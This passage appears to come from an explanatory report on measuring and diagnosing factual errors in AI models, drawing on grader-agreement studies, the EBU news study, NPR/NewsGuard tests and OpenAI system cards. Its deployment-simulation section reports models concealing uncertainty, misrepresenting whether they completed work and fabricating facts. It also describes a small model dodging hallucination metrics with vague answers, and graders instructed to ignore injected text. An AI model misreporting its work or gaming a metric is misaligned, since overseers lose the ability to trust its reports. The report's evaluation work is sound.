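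In its legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis searches for hallucinations in two steps. A "lister" model lists possible false statements and quotes the evidence. A "skeptic" model then compares each one with the case documents, upholds or dismisses it, and reassesses its severity. The second step should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch errors the lister missed. Three other graders, from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, mark the checklist and are told to ignore any text in the document meant to influence their verdict.

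In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), Badave, Borse and colleagues measured how well one such grader matched people. They collected 225 records of AI agents working on industrial tasks such as reading sensors and planning repairs. A language model labelled each record, and people then labelled it without seeing the model's label. Overall kappa was 0.456, almost the same as in the worked example above.

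Agreement varied widely by type of error. Kappa was about 0.6 or higher for false facts, for skipped or invented steps, and for agents acting outside their assigned role. It was about 0.2 or lower for conclusions that did not follow from the evidence and for references to earlier results that never existed. To catch a reference to a nonexistent result, a grader has to compare the statement with everything that came before it. A single overall kappa would hide that the grader's counts for these last two types are close to useless.

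The wording of the prompt can also bias a grader. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven models on 900 short answers that a person had labelled. Suppose the reference answer to "Who designed the library?" is "Ada Finch", and an assistant writes, "Ada Finch, who also designed the school", which is true. A grader told to flag anything the reference does not support will flag the remark about the school. A good grader told to flag only false or contradicted claims will accept it. For most combinations of grader and answering model, the second kind of prompt brought the verdicts closer to the human labels and made false alarms a smaller share of the errors. More capable graders were not always less biased.

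The stricter prompt is right for testing faithfulness to a supplied document, but the aim here was to measure factual accuracy. Every automated method still agreed with people much less than two people agreed with each other (0.81).

Different graders may also have different standards. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, three models received identical prompts, but their average pairwise kappa was only 0.118. Their raw agreement on one rare category was high only because all three nearly always answered "no", and they did not agree on which answers deserved a "yes". Changing the grader mid-study could therefore be mistaken for a change in the assistant.

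Graders may also favour answers from their own model family. Artificial Analysis found little sign of this in its panel of three graders but still averages their verdicts. Averaging reduces the influence of any one grader, though it doesn't help if all three make the same mistake. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that automated graders may overlook invented citations, as their experts did.

### Correcting a grader's count

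People can correct a grader's totals without relabelling every record. In the industrial study, 224 records had complete labels. The grader flagged 177 of them as faulty and people flagged 153; both flagged 141. The grader therefore caught 92% of the records that people considered faulty, missing 12, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 that they considered sound. Its labels gave an error rate of 79%, compared with 68% from the people's labels.

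To estimate such mistakes in a new batch, reviewers check a random sample of the answers the grader flagged and another of the answers it passed. If $F$ is the number flagged and $G$ the number passed, then:

$$\text{corrected count} = F \times u + G \times m$$

Here $u$ is the share of checked flags that reviewers uphold, and $m$ is the share of checked passes in which they find an error.

Suppose a grader flags 300 of 1,000 answers. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged answers and confirm errors in 80, then check 100 of the passed answers and find errors in 5. The corrected error count is $300 \times 0.80 + 700 \times 0.05 = 275$. This is fairly close to the grader's 300 only because an estimated 60 false alarms and 35 missed errors partly cancel out.

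The estimate of missed errors is also less certain. With 5 errors in a sample of 100, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%, or about 15 to 80 missed errors among the 700 passed answers. Many teams check only the flagged answers because they expect to find problems there, so they never learn how many errors the grader missed.

Reviewers should not see the grader's verdict before they reach their own, since it could influence them. Each type of error needs a separate correction, and the rare types need larger samples. Changing the assistant, the grader or the prompt can change both shares, so the team has to repeat the check after each change.

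## Error rates in deployed assistants and what they mean

The claim-level error rate is the share of all claims that are wrong or unsupported, and the response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error of a stated kind. The two can differ greatly. The four-sentence answer about the library in the previous section makes four claims, and the evidence contradicts one of them, so the claim-level rate is 25%. The response-level rate is 100%, because this is the only answer counted and it contains an error. If the reviewer also counts the wrong link and the missing "probably", three of the four claims are faulty and the claim-level rate rises to 75%.

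### One model, several rates

Published error rates can differ widely even for a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, lists several for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, 4.5% of its factual claims were incorrect. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, it answered 40% of the questions wrongly without web access. OpenAI calls both figures hallucination rates.

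The size of an improvement depends on the questions too. On the typical prompts, gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer errors per claim than OpenAI's earlier model o3. On requests for long factual answers, such as biographies, it made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. On SimpleQA, the error rate fell only from 46% to 40%.

A random sample of real conversations is the best guide to what users encounter, because common questions appear in it more often than rare ones. Usually only the company that runs the assistant can draw such a sample. Outsiders have to choose what to ask, as Full Fact did with its 22 questions, and the choice can largely determine the result. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of easy questions wrong and 40% of hard ones. Its error rate is 5.8% if a tenth of the questions are hard and 21% if half are.

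An assistant's error rate also depends on product settings. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used a router that sent most questions to a faster model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. The faster model got 9.6% of its claims wrong on typical prompts, about twice the rate of the slower one. ChatGPT's overall error rate depended on how the router divided questions between them.

### From claims to answers

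An answer with many claims has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each claim has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. A single claim is then right with probability $1-p$, and $n$ claims are all right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of claims are wrong, the chance of an error is 5% for an answer with one claim, 40% for an answer with ten and 92% for a report with fifty.

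According to the chart data from OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per answer. These were 95.5% of its claims, so it made about 7.5 claims in all ($7.2/0.955$). The formula gives $1-0.955^{7.5} \approx 0.29$, which implies errors in about 29% of answers. OpenAI's own response-level figure is 4.8%. The other models in the chart show a similar gap:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Claims per answer (calculated) | Answers with any error, by the formula | Answers with a major error, as measured |
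|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The main reason is probably that OpenAI's claim-level rate includes minor errors, while its response-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error. If errors were independent, about 0.65% of claims would have to contain a major error for 4.8% of answers to contain one. Roughly one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's incorrect claims would then be a major error. OpenAI does not publish the actual proportion.

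Errors also tend to cluster in the same answers, so they affect fewer answers than the formula predicts. If an assistant confuses the town library with another one, it may get the architect, the opening date and the cost wrong in one answer. Variation in length has a similar effect. If half the answers had one claim and half had 14, the average would still be 7.5, but the formula would give 4.5% for the short answers and 48% for the long ones, or 26% overall.

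Clustering is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With 7.5 claims per answer and 4.5% of them wrong, 100 answers contain about 34 wrong claims. If only 4.8% of answers contained errors, each faulty answer would need about seven wrong claims, almost every claim in an answer of average length. Whether or not errors are independent, at most about 34% of answers can contain one, which would happen if no answer had more than one wrong claim. The true share for gpt-5-thinking must therefore lie between 4.8% and about 34%.

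All these figures depend on the grader, a language model with web access. When people independently checked claims it had extracted, they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. Still, disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, unless the checked claims were unusually difficult. The comparison with o3 is more reliable than the error rate because the same grader judged both models, and many of its mistakes would affect both.

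By the same formula, if 3% of an assistant's answers contain an error, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A newsroom that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 3%, but not that it is close to zero.

### The BBC/EBU study

The study behind the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* used only response-level rates. According to the EBU, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to the 30 core questions and 353 answers to the broadcasters' own questions. The main results come from the core questions. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025 from the free versions of the four assistants, starting a new chat for each question.

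The broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants handled their journalism, so they put an instruction before each question, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for Deutsche Welle. Many of them normally try to block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks during the test. The journalists did not see the assistants' names and judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

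Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or chose "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Counting lesser issues too nearly doubles the rate, to 81%.

Sourcing caused the most trouble, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Accuracy followed at 20%, including errors in direct quotations, and then missing context at 14%. The EBU's raw counts allow a closer comparison of the assistants:

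| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy, leaving out quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the highest overall rate of significant issues but the lowest rate of significant factual errors outside quotations. Its problems were mostly with sourcing. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant issue. In 54%, it made claims about its sources that were false or impossible to verify, often by crediting the broadcaster without linking to the broadcaster's site. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers would have had a significant issue, instead of 45%.

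The instruction to "use our sources" may have caused some of the false credits. The EBU suggests that Gemini responded to it by naming the broadcaster in its text instead of finding and linking to its articles. People who ask about the news rarely add such an instruction, so they might see fewer false credits. The study has no comparison group without the instruction, so it is impossible to say how many fewer.

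The 2,709 answers cover many languages and broadcasters, but they are repeated attempts at the same 30 questions. The EBU drew these questions from real audience searches and did not try to trick the assistants, but it favoured questions that the most broadcasters had covered. Excluding sourcing issues, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A different list of 30 questions could therefore have produced a noticeably different total.

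The review process also has weaknesses. Project teams checked that every significant issue was supported by evidence and correctly classified, which should have removed many false alarms, but the EBU describes no similar check of the answers that reviewers had passed. It also does not report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating. The reviewers were judging how AI products treated their own employers' work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented reviewers from favouring one product over another, but they could still have been harsh on all of them.

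The journalists also did not use the same criteria to rate answers written by people or ordinary web search results. The 45% figure therefore shows that these assistants often fell short of an editorial standard, but not that users would have been better informed without them.

### Signs of improvement, and the missing follow-up

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare the two rounds using BBC reviews only. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 14 percentage points, which has a 95% interval of about 6 to 22 points if each answer is treated as an independent test. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

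The two rounds also differed in ways that could have pushed the results in opposite directions. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which might have made the second round look worse. But the EBU had to choose its questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which the assistants are known to handle poorly. This might have made the second round look better. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and showed no improvement in accuracy. Gemini improved most on accuracy, with its significant issues falling from 46% to 25% of answers.

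By the time the results appeared in October 2025, ChatGPT's default model was already GPT-5. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it was still citing the 2025 figures when it called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The main obstacle to repeating the research is labour, as journalists reported that one answer could take several hours to check. The EBU acknowledges that its method would need to change before it could serve as a regular benchmark.

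The company Forum AI ran a more recent test of news answers, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The difference between this 90% and the EBU's 45% a year earlier doesn't show that assistants got worse, because Forum AI's figure covers one subject, a different set of assistants and a different list of possible faults.

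### Better claims in longer answers

OpenAI's later tests show how claim-level and response-level error rates can give different impressions of the same model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer.

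The wording is ambiguous. Taken literally, a 23% higher chance of being correct would mean that GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right, since no model can exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of incorrect claims fell by 23%. An invented example shows how that could fit with the other figure:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 10 | 12.5 |
| Incorrect claims | 10% | 7.7% |
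| Correct claims per answer | 9 | 11.5 |
| Incorrect claims per answer | 1 | 0.96 |
| Answers with any error, by the formula | 65% | 63% |

The newer model gives users more correct information with almost the same number of mistakes. This would benefit people who want a detailed account of a subject, but those who need an answer with no errors would hardly notice a difference and would have more claims to check. Because padding an answer with easy facts also lowers the claim-level error rate, it is best to publish both rates and the average number of claims.

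### Conversations that users had flagged

For the GPT-5.5 comparison, OpenAI tested the models on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, after removing identifying details. It describes these conversations as especially likely to produce errors, so the resulting rates would be much too high as estimates for everyday use.

A sample of answers flagged by users has the advantage of concentrating on errors that bothered somebody, but users can flag only the errors they notice. They are more likely to report a wrong football score than an invented reference, which even the NASA experts usually missed. The sample also favours a new model over old ones, because it contains questions that exposed the old models' weaknesses, while the new model may have weaknesses that nobody has yet had a chance to flag.

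For GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended the same kind of test to record whether an answer repeated the specific error the user had flagged, as well as whether it contained any error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

These results are compatible because an answer can avoid the old mistake and make a new one. Suppose a user flagged an answer that dated the town library to 1947. If the new model gives the correct date, 1974, but names the wrong architect, its answer still counts as wrong on the first measure, even though the flagged error is gone. The second measure is useful for checking whether a known fault has been fixed, while the first is better for deciding how far to trust the next answer.

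### Deployment simulation

Before releasing a model, OpenAI also simulates the release to estimate how often each kind of behaviour will occur in ordinary use. It takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, leaves out those with images or other media, and deletes the assistant's last reply from each. The new model writes a replacement, and an automatic grader labels it.

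The labels cover behaviour that OpenAI considers misleading, and its graders also examine the model's reasoning, which users normally can't see in full. One label, "concealed uncertainty", judging by its name, applies when the reasoning includes a doubt that the answer leaves out. If so, it comes closer than most measures to capturing the gap between a model's internal confidence and its wording, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to internal confidence.

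In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many labels. About one in ten labels with no real change would therefore be expected to pass this test. This makes the 30% fall more convincing than the 10% fall, though the number of cases behind each also matters.

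OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's real conversations. For the misleading behaviours, the median error was a factor of 1.5, which would turn a real rate of 100 in 100,000 replies into an estimate of about 150 or 67. That error is much larger than a 10% change, so OpenAI compares one simulation with another instead of with real use. If both simulations exaggerate a behaviour equally, the exaggeration cancels out. Some of the error may remain, because GPT-5.6 Sol was continuing conversations in which GPT-5.5 had written all the earlier replies. In real use, GPT-5.6 Sol would have written those replies too, and the user might have responded differently.

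The label "fabricated facts" has been especially unreliable. A similar simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that its removal of personal details caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. For example, if the software deleted a name from the user's message but the model's reply still relied on it, a grader might think the model had made up the name.

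OpenAI played down the rises it saw for GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that fabricated facts are very rare overall and that the grader for that label is known to be less precise than others. When an error is this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they did in the earlier claim-checker example, and a small change in the grader's behaviour could look like a change in the model.

A very low rate of "fabricated facts" does not mean that false claims are rare. OpenAI lists the label as a form of deception, and it is evidently much narrower than "any incorrect claim", which applied to 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on typical prompts.

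### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Chatbots did well in a test designed to mislead them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, worked with NPR on the test and supplied the stories. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

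One of the leading questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots corrected the premise.

NPR graded each answer on three questions. Did it begin with an accurate answer or challenge the misleading premise? Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point? Did it reach the right conclusion? An answer with three yeses counted as a debunking, one with three noes as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

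The muddled category matters most when an answer includes a warning that readers may never reach. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a fake video. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunkings. Google objected to the method, saying that many "failed" responses offered useful context and links. This objection is partly valid for readers who finish the answer and follow the links, but in Meta AI's answer the false claim came first and sounded well sourced.

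Unlike the EBU, NPR compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge a false story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, so it passed if it had one good link, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. Even with this generous rule, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots.

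The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. However, the engines did not all show summaries for the same questions. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30, and Bing's for fewer than half. An engine could look more reliable than one that attempts every question if it skips the difficult ones, or less reliable if it shows summaries mainly for those.

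NPR checked only the central facts of each answer. A response that rejected the false story but gave a wrong date or cited an irrelevant page could still pass, whereas an EBU reviewer might have found a significant issue in it. NewsGuard had also prepared a fact-check of every story. Published fact-checks can help assistants a great deal. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

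The language of a question may matter too. When NPR asked in English how many Taiwanese had signed a petition for their president's removal, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate audit, NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed, and Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news sites. These examples involve different chatbots, so they do not isolate the effect of language, but they show why a good result in English may not hold in other languages.

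A year earlier, NewsGuard's (2025) audit of chatbots had produced much less encouraging results. According to the EBU, NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while false information became more common. The more favourable result in 2026 may reflect better products, but NPR used different stories and its own grading rules.

### Comparing the rates

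A fair comparison between two assistants needs the same questions, comparable settings, the same unit and severity threshold, and the same graders. Comparisons within one test usually come close to this, as when OpenAI used the same grader for gpt-5-thinking and o3. The rates below come from separate tests, so they are not suitable for ranking assistants or measuring progress between 2025 and 2026. The first three rows describe the same model.

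| Test | Questions | Assistant and settings | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts | gpt-5-thinking, with web browsing | Claims with any error | 4.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts | gpt-5-thinking, with web browsing | Answers with a major error | 4.8% |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Short factual questions from SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking, without the web | Questions answered wrongly | 40% |
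| Tow Center, February 2025 | Excerpts from news articles to identify | Eight AI search tools | Incorrect answers | Over 60% |
| EBU, May and June 2025 | 30 news questions, with an instruction about sources | Free versions of four assistants | Answers with a significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Questions about elections | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
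| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions about false stories spread by states | Six chatbots, with web access | Answers that did not fully debunk the story | About 25% |
| AA-Omniscience, December 2026 | Difficult questions on 42 topics | Claude Fable 5.2, from memory | Questions answered wrongly | About 12% |

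## Using error categories to find causes and choose fixes

A developer can learn from an error rate how often an assistant fails, but not what to repair. For example, an assistant might write "The library opened in 1947" about a town library that opened in 1974. A reviewer can label this "contradicted claim, wrong date" within minutes, but the label fits at least four causes. The model may never have learned the year, and the search may have found no page that gives it. The search may have returned a brochure with a misprint. The model may have received the town archive and misread the date. Or the model may have vaguely associated the library with the postwar decades and guessed. Better search would help with the first two and do little for the others.

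### Changing one thing at a time

An engineer who controls the system's inputs can separate these causes by changing one thing, running the question several times and restoring the original set-up before the next change. Supplying the right document is the substitution test described earlier. The other changes work in the same way:

| Change | Answers after the change | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
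| Rephrase the question, with the same documents | Mostly right | Missing information, since the model had what it needed |
| | Still wrong | Nothing for certain, since another wording might work |
| Supply the town archive | Mostly right | A general inability to use that page |
| | Still wrong | Poor search as the only cause |
| Remove all documents | Mostly right | Missing knowledge, so the documents probably misled the model |
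| | Still "1947" | The documents as the only source of the error |
| | Various years, or "I don't know" | A firmly learned false date |
| Permit "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" | A firmly learned false date, so the model was probably guessing |
| | Still "1947" | Pressure to answer as the only cause |

The documents have to stay the same when the question is rephrased, because new wording can change the search query, and a correct answer might then come from a better page.

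Suppose the assistant answers 1947 in nine of ten runs. Rephrasing the question makes no difference. Given the archive page, the assistant answers 1974 every time, and without documents it answers that it has no date. The wrong year almost certainly came from a document, so the engineer should look for the brochure in the search results and find out why it ranked above the archive page. A newer model might well repeat the misprint.

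These tests can fail to identify the causes when an error has two. If the brochure and the model's memory both give 1947, removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to be a cause. The engineer has to remove both at once to see their effect.

Assistants that search several times are harder to diagnose, because later searches depend on the results of earlier ones. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) measured this difficulty by planting faults at a known search and letting the system continue. Some faults were obvious, such as an empty list of results, while others changed a single fact on a relevant page. A diagnostic program then restored clean results for one search at a time, kept all other steps fixed and checked whether the answer became correct.

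On questions that needed three searches, the program identified the faulty search in 51% of failures when the fault was in the first search, 25% when it was in the second and 48% when it was in the third. Guessing would give about 33%. When the fault was a changed fact at the second search, the program identified it 59% of the time. Later searches had often already used the false result, so a clean page at one step could not undo its effects.

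When the system redid every step after the repaired one, the 59% fell to 14%. The program starts with the first search, and redoing everything after it also replaces a faulty second search, so the program probably attributes the second search's failures to the first. Each figure is based on only 21 to 51 failures, and the program had the correct answers, which an engineer investigating a live complaint may not have. It is safer to use such a test to narrow the fault to a range of steps than to a single step.

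Automatic diagnosis also depends on the thresholds its designers choose. *RAGExplorer* (2026) runs a fixed series of checks on each wrong answer and assigns one main cause. It accepts a search that found 70% of the necessary evidence, because systems can often answer correctly with that much. If the missing 30% caused the error, *RAGExplorer* still attributes the error to the model.

### Errors that rephrasing corrects

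Kim and colleagues build a whole classification on rephrasing. They put a question to a model, then repeat it in different words, with different instructions and with different settings for randomness, never adding a hint. If the answer to the original question was not correct, the question gets one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question produces the correct answer.
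- Expressed uncertainty: no version produces the correct answer, but at least one response admits doubt or declines to answer.
- Confabulation: every response is wrong and none admits doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap.

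The rule has some odd results. A single "I don't know" among hundreds of confident wrong answers changes the label from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination, even if the model answered the original question with a confident falsehood. But if the model first replies "I don't know" and then answers a rephrased version correctly, the question counts as a semantic illusion and therefore as a hallucination. The labels describe a model's behaviour across many versions of a question, so they are a poor way to classify one answer that a user saw.

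The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small open models, on short factual questions answered from memory. With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the team added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The models therefore admitted doubt at least once in most cases where they had confabulated, but that doesn't mean they would abstain reliably.

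About ten paraphrases were enough to produce fairly stable labels, which matched the labels from all 30 with a kappa of about 0.8. Some of this agreement arises because the ten paraphrases were among the 30. Across conditions, the labels agreed 85% of the time, even though Llama's responses had identical wording only 34% of the time.

Testing more paraphrases of a question can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts even if the model fails on later paraphrases. Between 18% and 24% of confabulations were relabeled this way as the set of paraphrases grew. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model has no accessible knowledge of the answer.

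Lucky guesses complicate this reading. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, ten independent guesses will include at least one right answer 65% of the time. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%, so some of these illusions may have been lucky guesses on questions whose answers the model had not learned. Requiring several correct answers before applying the label would reduce this problem.

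### What existing methods can correct

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged. Methods that act while the model writes, or that check its answer afterwards, corrected almost none. Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations.

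This may seem circular, since confabulations are defined as errors that persist when the question is rephrased. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rephrasing. This is partly convincing, but errors on questions that a model sometimes gets right are likely to be easier to fix by any method, so the labels may partly measure difficulty rather than two separate causes.

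The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which are the errors readers can most easily spot. A detector can therefore look effective by flagging answers that already admit doubt. Once the labels accounted for the "I don't know" instruction, these detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. Their miss rates varied greatly between methods, so the evidence is stronger for the large gap in correction than for the smaller differences in detection.

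Few researchers separate these kinds of error. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models, all with "hallucination" in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% defined hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident error, 21% as output that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% as self-contradiction. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

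Among the 31 papers that the audit examined in most depth, about 14 concluded that the model needed outside knowledge or retraining, but about ten of those had never tested whether rephrasing removed the error. It makes sense to try ten paraphrases first, since that takes much less work than building a new search system. The three labels are not enough for an assistant that already searches, because they don't cover errors caused by a bad document.

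### Matching the remedy to the cause

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) went from labelling errors to fixing them. Their system splits documents into passages, searches for relevant ones, ranks them and passes the best to a model. They defined 16 types of error, each belonging to one of these stages, and used a language model to label 832 wrong answers to 3,108 questions.

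One common fault was splitting a text where its parts depended on each other. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed a passage with the answer because it mentioned only "the country". Another was failing to retrieve a necessary passage. The team began splitting documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, then asked all the questions again:

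| Stage blamed for the error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents | 239 | 88 |
| Searching | 262 | 130 |
| Ranking | 59 | 28 |
| Writing the answer | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

The share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. The team made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown, but there were fewer errors at the stages the team had tried to fix.

Web search can have a similarly large effect on hard questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. Many of the remaining errors were details that the cited source did not support. One answer correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper requires answers that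 do not change over time. The model already had a suitable source, so the remedy is to check the claim against it rather than find more documents.

Product announcements give less information about causes. VentureBeat reports that in OpenAI's tests on subjects such as medicine and law, GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8% less than its predecessor with web search and 19.7% less without it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* says the model better balances what it finds online with its own knowledge. But the percentages compare two whole models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better balancing.

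Checking claims before the user sees the answer could catch unsupported details, but deleting every flagged claim would also remove some correct ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker flagged 77 unsupported claims and 163 supported ones. Deleting all of them would raise the assistant's claim precision from 90% to 97%, but it would also remove 18% of the supported claims. Searching again for evidence before deleting a claim would probably save some of those supported claims.

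Citation checks work very well for dead links. The link-checking tool that Rao and colleagues gave to GPT-5.1 also cut dead links from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. The tool could not tell whether 10–20% of the links in the three stronger models' final answers were live, often because a site blocked automated visits.

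Correcting a bad reference is riskier than flagging it. *CiteAnchor* (2026) tested systems on faulty references, including some for which nobody could identify a real source. In those cases the right response is to flag the reference and suggest nothing. The CiteAnchor system did this 92.4% of the time, but a web-search method using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so only 31.0% of the time. The web-search method also found sources for more of the repairable references, so an editor who checks every suggestion might prefer it. A system that inserts corrections automatically should use a more cautious method.

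Abstaining or hedging is a suitable fix when no available source can settle the question. Kim and colleagues changed the models' behaviour with an "I don't know" instruction, without training. Leung and colleagues recommend training for cases where a model should have abstained, but their experiment changed only how the system split and retrieved documents. GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower rate of concealed uncertainty than GPT-5.5, but the models differ in more than their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much training contributed.

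### Fixes that move errors elsewhere

In Leung and colleagues' experiment, errors in writing the answer rose from 272 to 288, and fabricated content rose from 34 cases to 53. Some questions that used to fail for lack of a passage now reached the writing stage and could fail there, so the increases don't necessarily mean that the model got worse at writing. If every question that didn't fail for lack of a passage reached that stage with adequate evidence, the model failed on 10.7% of those questions before the change and 10.1% after it.

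By the same calculation, the rate of fabricated content still rose from about 1.3% to 1.9%. The extra passages may have led the model to fabricate more, but the automatic labels are too unreliable to be sure, since they matched people's labels on the type of error only 40.3% of the time.

A model can also avoid false claims by saying very little. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) trained several models to base their answers on supplied passages and cite them. One small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, did not learn to cite, but it avoided hallucination by giving noncommittal answers that contained no specific facts. A team that measured only unsupported claims would have counted those answers as a success.

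A model that abstains more often to avoid errors may also withhold many correct answers, as in a simulation by Yona and colleagues.

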